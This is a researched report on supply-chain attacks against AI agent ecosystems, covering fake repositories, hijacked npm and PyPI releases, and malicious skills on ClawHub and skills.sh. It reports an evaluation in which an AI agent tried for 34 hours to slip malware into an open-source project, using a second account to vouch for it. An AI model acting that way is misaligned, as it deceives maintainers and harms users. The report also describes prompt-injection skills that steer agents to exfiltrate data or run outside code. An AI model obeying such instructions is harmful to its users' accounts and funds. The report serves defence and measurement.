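Attackers change the names they imitate to follow the news. In IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026), Jai Minton of Huntress says they disguise malware as "whatever the hot tool of the day is". When Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, attackers had fake "leaked" copies on GitHub within 24 hours, according to Trend Micro. The copies were part of an operation that had imitated more than 25 brands since February. The operation also spread GhostSocks and one of the infostealers that Huntress had found, although neither company shows that the same people were responsible.

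Netskope links the campaign behind the fake Docker repository to more than 300 malicious packages, including cheats for computer games and a supposed phone tracker. It calls the campaign "TroyDen's Lure Factory", after a name the operator used on Telegram. Netskope found the same program in the OpenClaw, phone-tracker and fishing-game repositories, which is good evidence that one group ran all three.

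The campaign continued after Netskope's March report. Netskope's *Developers in the Crosshairs* (2026), from 3 August, describes more copies of well-known repositories, this time related to Claude, the image generator ComfyUI, AI coding assistants and programming guides. The attackers hid malware in a subfolder or changed the download links, but the front page still looked authentic and listed the original contributor. The malware eventually installed one of several infostealers.

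Netskope found victims mainly in North America, Asia and southern Europe, and the worst affected sectors were finance, banking and technology. This may partly reflect where its customers are, and Netskope does not report how many victims there were.

### Who noticed

The table compares the main cases. The clean period runs from the copy's first appearance to its first known malicious change, except where the records begin later.

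| Case | Source of the copied material | Clean period | How users arrived | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass copying, 2023–24 | Hundreds of small projects | None | Familiar names, forums, Discord | GitHub's automatic checks for most, Apiiro for many others |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Postmark's server on GitHub | About two days | Name on npm, possibly recommendations | Koi's monitoring software |
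| Fake OpenClaw installers, February 2026 | Cloudflare's moltworker | None known | Bing's AI suggestion | Huntress, after an infection |
| OpenClaw Docker repository, February–March 2026 | OpenClaw and new working code | At least 15 days | Probably GitHub topics and search | Netskope's detection software |
| Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Paperclip's full source code | Six days on skills.sh | skills.sh, including its trending list | Zenity, while testing skills |
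| Cloned AI repositories, August 2026 | Well-known AI and programming projects | Not reported | Not reported | Netskope, while tracking an infostealer |

Koi, Netskope and Zenity found malware by looking at what the software did. Koi's system detected a change in postmark-mcp's behaviour between versions, and Netskope's detected the program from the Docker repository when it ran. Zenity found the Paperclip skills while running a large batch of skills in a test environment for a conference talk. The Paperclip skills might have stayed up longer if Zenity had chosen a different batch or given the talk a month later.

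Huntress learned of the fake installers on 9 February, a week after they appeared, because one customer's computer showed signs of infection. GitHub removed them within eight hours of Huntress's report. By 11 February, someone had created a near-identical installer under another account. Nobody knows how many people had used the original installers on computers that no security company was monitoring.

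These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger. They also mostly see their own customers and the registries they choose to test, so we can't infer from their cases how common such copies are. Their reports would leave out any copy that has not yet turned malicious.

Apiiro found that users occasionally spread the malware by forking an infected repository without realising it, which created another copy under an innocent person's name. Zenity warns that the Paperclip instructions may survive in other repositories and on users' machines. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that a different family of fake skills was still in 487 public repositories on 26 November, 413 of them forks.

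## Trust in maintainers: handovers, stolen accounts and release systems

A user who installs the genuine program still depends on its maintainers. They can change what the program does by publishing an update, which runs with the same access to files, accounts and keys as the version the user chose. Few users read the changes. The project's name and address stay the same, so trust on first use gives no warning. The maintainers of a dependency, such as LiteLLM, have similar power over people who have never heard of them.

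A harmful update to a genuine project can have three causes:

- **An untrustworthy maintainer:** someone obtains the right to publish and then misuses it.
- **A stolen account:** the maintainer is honest, but a thief publishes with their password or token.
- **A hijacked release system:** an attacker triggers the project's automated publishing process, or takes the key that the process uses.

Projects need separate defences against dishonest maintainers and stolen accounts, such as background checks for the first and stronger passwords for the second.

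### event-stream and XZ Utils

event-stream is a small JavaScript library for processing data as it arrives. In 2018 it had about two million downloads a week, but its author, Dominic Tarr, had stopped using it years before. When a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him and offered to maintain it, Tarr handed over the publishing rights.

On 9 September 2018, the new maintainer, right9ctrl, released a version of event-stream that depended on another package, flatmap-stream. That package was harmless until 5 October, when a new version added malicious code. The code targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys of users with large balances, and it did nothing in most other programs. By then right9ctrl had also released a newer major version of event-stream without the dependency, so anyone who reviewed only the latest code would have found nothing wrong.

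Developers noticed the problem because the malicious code used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a warning in an unrelated tool. One of them, Ayrton Sparling, traced the warning to its source and reported it publicly on 20 November. npm removed flatmap-stream six days later, 52 days after the malicious version appeared.

The attack on XZ Utils took far more patience. Almost every Linux system includes these compression tools, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021 and kept doing useful work. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. These accounts had almost no other history, so investigators suspect they were part of the same operation. By early 2023, Jia Tan could accept changes to the code and soon began publishing releases.

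On 24 February 2024, 28 months after that first patch, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular key run commands on affected computers through SSH. Some of the instructions that activated it were in the release archive but not in the public repository, so a review of the repository alone would have missed them.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then, only test and development versions of Debian, Fedora and a few other Linux distributions had included the backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

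The event-stream attacker gained control by sending an email, while Jia Tan first did more than a year of real work on XZ Utils. Most volunteers who offer to help a tired maintainer are honest, and projects would not survive without them. But a good track record is weaker evidence of honesty in an agent framework than in most software, because the records are so short. OpenClaw is only 13 months old, and Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than twice that long before adding the backdoor.

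The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent ran Anthropic's model with its cyber safeguards switched off. The agent spent 34 hours trying to get malware accepted into an unrelated project. It hid the malware beside a working bug fix and, after a bystander raised the alarm, used a second account to vouch for the code. The maintainer rejected the change, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

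### Stolen accounts and the Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintains several widely used npm packages, entered his login details on a fake npm website after receiving a convincing email. The attackers used his account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The community caught the attack within about two hours. Junon had a long record as a maintainer and had done nothing dishonest, but that did not protect users.

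A week later, attackers automated this kind of theft with Shai-Hulud, a worm, which is a program that spreads by itself. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords, keys and tokens and posted them in a public GitHub repository. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of the developer's other packages. The worm could then spread in the same way from anyone who installed one of those.

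GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second version of the Shai-Hulud worm infected more than 700 in November 2025. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports another infected release in October 2026.

Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026) describes a similarly fast campaign that poisoned 170 legitimate npm and PyPI packages within five hours on 11 May. One was the official Python package of Mistral, a French AI company. The malicious version had no matching release in Mistral's source repository. Users could have noticed this by checking the repository, but package managers don't normally do so.

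People who run an agent and also publish software are especially exposed, because a thief can use the tokens on the agent's computer to reach everyone who installs that software.

### How Cline came to install OpenClaw

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records a single change, an extra installation step that put OpenClaw on the user's computer. The program was otherwise identical to the previous release.

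The attacker probably obtained the token through Cline's release system. On 9 February, security researcher Adnan Khan had published a way to reach the project's publishing keys through an AI model that sorted bug reports. The model read text from strangers and could run commands, so a stranger could give it instructions by filing a report. Cline closed this route and tried to revoke the exposed keys, but at least one npm token still worked eight days later.

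According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and the team had published a corrected version by 11:23 a.m., almost eight hours later. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release at 3:40 a.m. (11:40 UTC), 14 minutes after it appeared, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. Cline might have avoided most of the delay if somebody with the power to withdraw a release had been on call.

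The same entry gives about 90,000 downloads a week for the program. If people downloaded it at an even rate, the number of downloads in eight hours would be:

90,000 × 8 / 168 ≈ 4,300

This rough estimate counts downloads by automated systems as well as by people. Cline says its code editor extensions, which have millions of users, were never affected.

Cline also stresses, correctly, that the attacker delivered no malicious code. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and can do little until someone sets it up. But thousands of computers may have received an agent framework their owners had not asked for, and the attacker could have used the same access to install an infostealer. Nobody has explained why the attacker chose OpenClaw.

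### The MemTensor attack on an OpenClaw plugin

MemTensor makes MemOS, open-source software that gives AI agents long-term memory. The company offers a plugin for OpenClaw on npm and a package called MemoryOS on PyPI. On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of both genuine packages under their usual names. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, notes that both had a long history of normal releases.

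Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin were malicious. Versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, and it is unclear who published them. When researchers found the attack, the newest version of each package was malicious, so users who installed either one without specifying a version would have received the malware.

The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the malware started with OpenClaw's Gateway and ran again each time the plugin recalled a memory, when the plugin passed the user's prompt to the malware. The malware looked for keys, including those to cloud services, code repositories and package registries, and sent them to the attacker. Blocking packages from running scripts during installation, as some careful users do, would not have helped because the malware ran only once the plugin was in use.

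SafeDep, a security company, traced the theft to MemTensor's own release process on GitHub. The attackers changed the process to send them the npm and PyPI publishing tokens. They needed permission to change the repository, and as of 28 September nobody had confirmed how they got it. They may have used a stolen maintainer account, in which case the attack combined two of the three failures.

PyPI had quarantined MemoryOS by 23 September, when the first reports appeared. The malicious npm versions were still available that day but were gone by 28 September, so they were online for about five days at most. The number of victims is unknown. The malware could spread like Shai-Hulud, but Aikido, the company that discovered the campaign, found no other infected projects.

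| Case | How the attacker could publish | Time available | Known reach | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Tarr handed over the project | 52 days | Library with about two million weekly downloads; one wallet targeted | A warning in another tool |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Collin accepted a long-term contributor | 34 days before discovery | Test and development versions of Linux | Slow logins |
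| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen tokens | Varied by package | More than 500 packages | Developers and security companies |
| Cline, February 2026 | Token probably taken through the release system | About 8 hours | Roughly 4,300 downloads, by estimate | StepSecurity's monitoring |
| MemTensor, September 2026 | Tokens taken from the release system | At most about five days on npm | Two packages; victims unknown | Aikido's research |

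The attacks by trusted contributors lasted longest. This may be partly because companies now monitor npm closely, which few did in 2018. A quiet change from a known contributor is also harder to recognise as an attack than a sudden release from a stolen account.

### Protecting the release system

In the Cline and MemTensor cases, the attackers stole long-lived tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token. The registry accepts releases from one specified automated process, which proves its identity each time with a short-lived credential.

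An attestation that names a project's build system doesn't protect users if an attacker can start the build process or change what it builds. Trend Micro describes such an attack on elementary-data, a Python package. The attacker triggered the project's own release system, which built, signed and published a malicious version. An attestation naming that system would have been accurate despite the malicious code.

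*Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) treats stolen credentials as a kind of insider threat. This makes sense because a release system can't distinguish a thief with a maintainer's key from the maintainer. The guide covers trusted publishing, the revocation of old credentials, and release approvals, which require a person to agree before the system publishes anything. Approval by a second person might have stopped the elementary-data release, and revoking all old credentials would have stopped Cline's.

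GitHub has also changed npm and its automation service, GitHub Actions. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described the changes in July. The MemTensor and Tensorlake attacks came later, so the changes did not close every route of attack, though they may have prevented other attacks.

### Who controls OpenClaw

OpenClaw began as Steinberger's personal project. In February 2026 he announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". The foundation launched in July, and he continued to lead the project in the meantime.

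A US non-profit foundation now runs OpenClaw, with ten named full-time employees, six of them engineers. The chief architect, Vincent Koc, was an early core maintainer. Some other maintainers work for companies that use the software, including Red Hat and Tencent. The foundation promises to keep the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it.

Steinberger still has the most influence. The foundation stated in its launch announcement that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The foundation is legally separate from OpenAI, but Steinberger is an OpenAI employee and leads Claw Labs, a team there that works on product improvements shared with OpenClaw. OpenAI is also a major donor and pays for some of the project's use of language models.

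Other organisations provide some counterweight to OpenAI. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and Watt (2026) announced Red Hat's sponsorship in September in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. The foundation also says it works with more than 30 organisations. None of this shows who would prevail if the interests of OpenAI and OpenClaw's users conflicted. The foundation's announcement doesn't describe how its board can overrule Steinberger or list who can publish a release.

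OpenClaw is still adding features, despite claims that it is now maintenance-only. Steinberger's new job and the drop in commits in June may have given that impression. In September, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported a major update to installation, memory, plugins and security, along with new collaboration features. OpenClaw's release notes for an October version, *v2026.10.1* (2026), list further additions, such as full backups and a way to discover installed skills. In November, The New Stack's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) still described Koc as the foundation's chief architect.

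Active development has risks too, because each release can introduce mistakes. In the post *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*, OpenClaw's developers described two troubled releases in April and explained what they would change. Public accounts of failures help users judge maintainers by showing how they behave when something goes wrong.

### Judging the maintainers of a new fork

A new fork has no such history, so users have to rely on other evidence.

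A maintainer's name is the most obvious sign of trustworthiness, but it is useful only if someone else can confirm it. The Jia Tan account had an email address and years of public work, yet nobody seems to have met the person behind it. The developer of postmark-mcp apparently used a real name and still stole emails. A maintainer whose employer, university or long-standing colleagues publicly confirm the connection has more to lose and is easier to hold responsible.

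An institution can provide that confirmation. Nous Research backs Hermes Agent, a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong backs nanobot, and Sipeed backs PicoClaw. An institution can also keep a project going when one person leaves. Users should confirm the connection on the institution's own website, because anyone can put a famous name on a repository. But institutional backing offers little protection against theft. Attackers published under the names of Cline and MemTensor, although organisations backed both.

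Review rules can limit the damage one person can do, provided they cover releases as well as source code. If a second person has to approve every code change but one person can upload any file as the finished program, that person can still release unreviewed code. XZ Utils had this problem, as its release archives contained material that was not in the repository. Users can often see on GitHub whether other people review changes, but they usually can't see who approves a release.

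The number of people who can publish releases is harder to interpret. Suppose that each has a 1% chance per year of losing their account to a thief, and that these thefts are independent. With one release holder, the yearly risk is 1%. With five who can each publish alone, it is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

If two of the five have to approve each release, a thief needs two accounts, and the risk falls to:

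1 − 0.99^5 − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 ≈ 0.1%

The arrangement also helps when someone is ill or has lost interest. If each person is unavailable 10% of the time, a project with one release holder can't publish an urgent fix 10% of the time. A project that needs any two of five people is stuck only when fewer than two are available:

0.1^5 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 ≈ 0.05%

The percentages are illustrative, and real thefts are not always independent. A worm can spread from one maintainer's computer to another's, and a patient attacker could try to become two of the five people under different names. The calculation also assumes that nobody can get around the approval rule. Giving an automated system a token that lets it publish alone effectively adds another release holder, and attackers took such tokens from MemTensor.

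npm shows which accounts can publish a package, so users can at least count them, but it doesn't list the tokens those accounts have created. A fork with two or more identifiable release holders, public reviews and trusted publishing is a better choice than one with a single anonymous owner. But many small forks have only one developer, who may be entirely honest and simply have nobody to share the work with.

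### When a fork rescues its users

If the maintainer of an open-source project turns malicious, disappears or takes the project in a direction users dislike, the licence allows someone else to copy the last good version and continue developing it.

The Great Suspender was a browser extension that paused unused tabs and had about two million users. Its developer sold it to an unknown buyer in June 2020, and Google disabled it in February 2021 because it contained malware. Volunteers removed the tracking from the older code and published the result as The Marvellous Suspender. In this case, the fork was safer than the version with the official name.

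The possibility of a fork can also restrain maintainers even if nobody forks their project. For example, if OpenAI took control of OpenClaw, the MIT licence would still let others continue the existing code as a fork. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have built products on OpenClaw according to its announcement of the foundation's launch, could afford to hire maintainers for the fork.

A fork can also protect users by accident. One that waits a few weeks before merging upstream changes would have avoided the malicious versions of Cline and MemTensor's plugin. Debian's stable version escaped the XZ backdoor because it used an older release. But the same delay leaves known flaws unfixed, so a careful fork has to take security fixes quickly and delay other changes.

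Rescuing a project also requires people who will do the work. A user who left OpenFang, which is dormant, for one of its little-noticed community forks would depend on an almost unknown maintainer.

Rescue forks are also hard to tell from look-alikes, because both ask users to leave the official project for an unfamiliar address. The best confirmation is a link from the old maintainer, posted on the original repository. If that person has disappeared or can no longer be trusted, users can look for endorsements from several established contributors and ask someone to compare the fork with the last release before the trouble began. This comparison can show that the new maintainers started from clean code, but users still have to trust them with later updates.

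## Skill marketplaces: who may publish and how much is malicious

Even an agent framework with careful maintainers gets most of its skills from strangers. Two of the best-known sources are ClawHub, which stores skills that authors upload, and skills.sh, which lists skills that people install from GitHub.

### From author to agent

In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no evidence that ClawHub scanned uploads.

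OpenClaw then tightened the rules several times. Steinberger first let users report skills, and ClawHub hid any skill that three people had reported. Later in February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub had begun scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and rescanning it daily. OpenClaw said it would block skills judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and approve benign ones automatically. The scan ran separately from publication, so people may have been able to install a skill before the scan was complete.

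According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now keeps a new release out of search and prevents installation until it passes automated checks. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or take too long, the release never appears. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that OpenClaw can also hide listings and ban accounts. Neither guide mentions any requirement that a person read each skill before publication. The minimum age for a GitHub account may have risen too, since a user's guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that gives the minimum as 14 days.

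ClawHub's rules are stricter for plugins than for skills. A plugin's name includes its owner, and only someone with publishing rights for that owner can publish under that name. Plugin publishers can also set up trusted publishing, while automated skill publishing still needs a stored token.

A skill appears on skills.sh once people use Vercel's tool to install it from a public GitHub repository. Authors don't submit skills to the site, which Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls "a leaderboard, not a registry". The first installation also triggers a review in which the language model Claude reads the skill's files, so at least one person has downloaded the skill before the review. Claude reviews the skill again if its contents change.

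Vercel hides suspicious skills from its rankings and search results, but anyone with the address can still open their pages, which show a warning. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* announced additional checks by three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. Vercel removes a skill from the directory only if it fails every partner's audit, according to *About skills.sh*. The Paperclip copies stayed on the site for 22 days after they turned malicious.

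Some other catalogues also list skills without requiring anyone to submit them. SkillsMP and skills.rest collect skills from public GitHub repositories, and TanStack's *Get Listed on the Registry* describes a service that finds npm packages containing skills. According to GitHub's *gh skill publish*, skills published with GitHub's tool must pass format checks, such as checks of the name and required fields.

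| | ClawHub now | skills.sh | npm and PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a listing begins | The author uploads files | Someone installs the skill | The author uploads files |
| Where the files are | On ClawHub | In the author's GitHub repository | In the registry |
| Security check before the first installation | Automated checks have to pass | None | Usually none |
| Response to malware | ClawHub doesn't publish it | Vercel hides it or removes the listing | The registry removes it |

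ClawHub's current written rules are stricter than those of npm and PyPI, which have traditionally published packages immediately and removed malicious ones later. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the major skill marketplaces require no security review, but this is no longer true of ClawHub if automated checks count as review.

Li, Wu and colleagues also describe the earlier ChatGPT plugin system, in which OpenAI required automated and human checks before listing a plugin. OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. The researchers attribute its low uptake to the programming knowledge that plugins required and to the plugins' limited abilities, not to the reviews. Anyone who can write instructions can make a skill, so a skill registry has far more submissions to review.

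### The ClawHavoc campaign

The earliest malicious ClawHub skill in Antiy's timeline appeared on 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for the betting site Polymarket. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills by 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of those 386.

Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones. Koi attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

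The attackers imitated tools that people were likely to search for. Koi lists 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, 57 for YouTube, 51 for finance and social media, 34 for Polymarket, 28 for updating software, and 29 with names like ClawHub's. Its category counts add up to 345, ten more than the campaign's total, so they are approximate. Many skills were near-copies of each other. OpenSourceMalware found 28 versions of one auto-updater whose names differed only by a random ending.

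The malicious skills came with professional-looking documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long. In the prerequisites section, the attackers claimed that the skill needed a helper program to work. They sent Windows users to a download on GitHub and asked Mac users to paste a command into the terminal, both of which installed malware.

Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic, an infostealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes passwords, browser data, login keys, chat sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record what the user typed.

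The attackers relied on someone following the false setup instructions, so they didn't need a flaw in OpenClaw. The fake ClawHub tool worked the same way. Antiy suggests that technically skilled users were vulnerable because they often install extra components to make AI tools work. They may be wary of an email attachment but less suspicious of a setup guide in a place where developers share software.

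By 5 February, Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, from only 12 accounts. The two most active accounts had uploaded 677 and 390, so their share was:

(677 + 390) / 1,184 ≈ 90%

A daily limit on how many skills each new account could publish would have slowed the campaign considerably. The attackers could have used more accounts, but each would have needed a GitHub account at least a week old.

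OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times before he replied. On 3 February, the project announced that it had manually removed the reported skills. OpenSourceMalware still found most of them in the project's public archive on GitHub, and two days later Antiy found 60 malicious packages from another account on ClawHub itself, with 14,285 downloads in total. Neither company reports how many people ran the malware or what they lost.

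### How common malicious skills are

Other researchers got very different results. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a study for the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) examined 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

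| Measured by | Source of the skills | Malicious | Examined | Share | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, about 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | Researcher validated the findings |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 | About 7.7% | Continued scanning |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, including past skills, to 3 February | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% | Manual confirmation of some flagged skills |
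| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% | Harmful behaviour in a test, then manual review |
| Antiy | ClawHub's history, to 5 February | 1,184 packages | Not stated | Unknown | Antiy's own classification |

Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, also cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious.

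Timing explains much of the difference between these estimates. Koi ran its first audit during a mass upload. The 354 skills from hightower6eu alone would have made up about 12% of a registry with 2,857 listings. Liu and colleagues collected skills in January from sites that index GitHub, so their sample came from different registries and mostly predates the attack.

Koi's later figure is lower because ClawHub grew quickly. Between its two counts, the registry gained about 7,843 skills and Koi found 483 more malicious ones. If all of those were among the new skills, the share of malicious additions was:

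483 / 7,843 ≈ 6.2%

The standard of proof matters more when comparing Koi with Snyk, because they examined the same registry in the same week. Snyk's scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 of the 3,984 skills, or 13.4%, which is close to Koi's 11.9%. Snyk's researchers didn't have time to check every flagged skill by hand, and they warn that the 76 they confirmed as malicious, or 1.9%, is a minimum. Koi's figure is probably nearer the truth for that week, since almost all the skills it counted used the same false instructions, which makes innocent explanations unlikely.

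Antiy's total of 1,184 malicious packages is harder to compare because Antiy doesn't say whether it counted new versions separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each skill from an author once, however many versions it had. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu, nearly twice as many as OpenSourceMalware found. It also reports that 3,498 skills remained on ClawHub after the clean-up, but most of the malicious packages were no longer among them, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would not give the share of skills that were malicious.

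In the strictest test, Liu and colleagues searched the 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake keys and watched what it did. 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers agreed that 157 of those were malicious.

This method misses attacks that start later or need several sessions. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. Applied to all 4,130, that would add about 78 malicious skills:

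(157 + 78) / 98,380 ≈ 0.24%

Another 93.2% of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that the test hadn't activated. If these were all malicious too, the malicious share would be about 4.2%, but many may be harmless. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, so the true share could also be higher than 4.2%.

Higher percentages often measure something other than malice. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an earlier study of 42,447 skills, found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them. A careless author can put the user at risk without trying to steal anything, for example by asking the agent to print a password.

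The figures are also based on counts of listings, so an attacker who uploads 28 copies of one fake updater raises the share of malicious skills much more than the chance that somebody installs one. All of these measurements date from January and February, so they don't show how common malicious skills are under ClawHub's current rules.

### What the malicious skills contained

Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful or risky features in the 157 malicious skills they studied, an average of four each. Of these features, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in program files. A scanner that checks only program files would miss most of them.

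The most common type of malicious skill was designed to steal data. These 110 skills (70%) fetched and ran code from elsewhere, often to collect passwords and keys, without trying to override the agent's rules. Another 16 (10%) contained instructions meant to override those rules but didn't fetch and run outside code, and they were less likely to send data to an attacker. Eight skills combined both methods.

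Of the 157 skills, 73% did something their documentation didn't disclose. One named math-calculator gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and an email skill secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. Neither an ordinary name nor the length of the instructions indicated whether a skill was safe.

A few people were again responsible for much of the malware. One attacker made about 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%), using templates to imitate well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

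Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code in all 76 of their confirmed cases, and 91% also used prompt injection. They suggest that the two work well together because the attacker can use prompt injection to persuade the agent to run code that a person would reject. These findings are consistent with the low share of program files in Liu and colleagues' results, since an attacker can write a harmful command directly in SKILL.md.

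### Why instructions are a different risk from code

An agent follows a skill's instructions using the user's access to files and accounts, whereas a software library's manual can only mislead its reader. An attacker may therefore not need to write a program. If the agent can already send email, for example, a sentence asking it to forward certain messages could be enough.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* identifies three weaknesses in the format itself:

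- **No boundary between data and instructions.** An agent can treat a web page as information and refuse orders that appear in it. It can't use the same rule for a skill, because the whole purpose of the file is to give it instructions.
- **Lasting approval.** A user may approve a skill once and then let it read files, download code and contact other computers without another question.
- **No binding list of permissions.** Authors don't have to state everything a skill needs, and nothing in the format holds them to what they do state. Users therefore can't easily tell whether a sandbox is strict enough.

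Vercel says, "Skills are prompt injections by design." Its reviewers look for skills that a user couldn't read and understand, such as those with disguised code or little content beyond a link. They don't flag a skill merely for giving the agent forceful instructions or reading stored settings.

This approach makes sense because people without programming experience can read written instructions, unlike most programs. OpenSourceMalware found its first malicious ClawHub skill within minutes, and many of the attackers had put the harmful part in the opening paragraph. Attacks through instructions are also less reliable than ordinary malware, since the model may refuse or the host machine may block the command.

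Researchers describe the victim's role in ClawHavoc differently. Antiy emphasises that the attackers tricked people into installing the malware themselves. Koi's report, written in the voice of its OpenClaw agent, suggests that an agent would install a prerequisite if a skill listed one. Both are possible. OpenClaw's default settings let the agent run commands without asking, so an attack designed to fool a person might work without that person reading anything.

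A skill's instructions can also change after it has been reviewed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill had agents fetch new instructions from Moltbook's website every few hours. The researchers found no attack, but whoever controlled the website could have sent harmful instructions to what they describe as 1.5 million users. Scanning the installed file wouldn't reveal instructions the website sent later.

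### What remained from February to May

The attacks continued despite scanning by VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned their publishers.

Two of the five skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. The attacker used nearly the same false setup instructions as in ClawHavoc, with a different server and a different infostealer. ClawHub had given one a "Pass" and the other no verdict. A third skill installed Atomic from a server that researchers had publicly linked to the first wave more than three months earlier. Another company, JFrog, had already reported that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

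The other two skills made money for their authors without installing an infostealer. One of them, money-radar, offered financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its author instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products before answering and always to use the referral links in it. The user received what looked like independent advice from their own agent, but the author chose the products, could change the list at any time and earned the commission.

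The letssendit skill instructed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token. Its author could buy the token first at the lowest price and sell when outsiders mistook the agents' purchases for real demand. Unit 42 calls this fraud but doesn't report how much anyone lost.

The five cases show that old methods still worked after the first clean-up, but they don't measure how common such skills were. Unit 42's findings are not fully independent of Koi's, because Palo Alto Networks now offers Koi's security product to its customers. On 1 June, after the period Unit 42 studied, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

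Some fake updaters from the first wave also created a scheduled task that kept the computer in contact with the attacker after the user deleted the skill.

### Skills that depend on other skills

A skill can include instructions to use another skill, install a package from npm or PyPI, or connect to an outside service, so a user who reads one SKILL.md file may not see everything the agent will use.

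In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool to find dependencies in the text of skills and ran it on 1.43 million skills that they downloaded through SkillsMP in June. In a test on 500 hand-labelled skills, the tool found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct.

The tool found at least one dependency in 36.6% of the skills. Services were the most common kind (22.3%), followed by packages (15.5%) and other skills (8.9%). But only 1.4% of all skills had a field for declaring dependencies, and only 20% gave a version number.

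npm packages normally list their dependencies in a file that software can read, which lets npm offer a command that warns about known flaws. Skill authors often mention dependencies only in ordinary sentences, so a similar command for skills first has to work out what those sentences mean.

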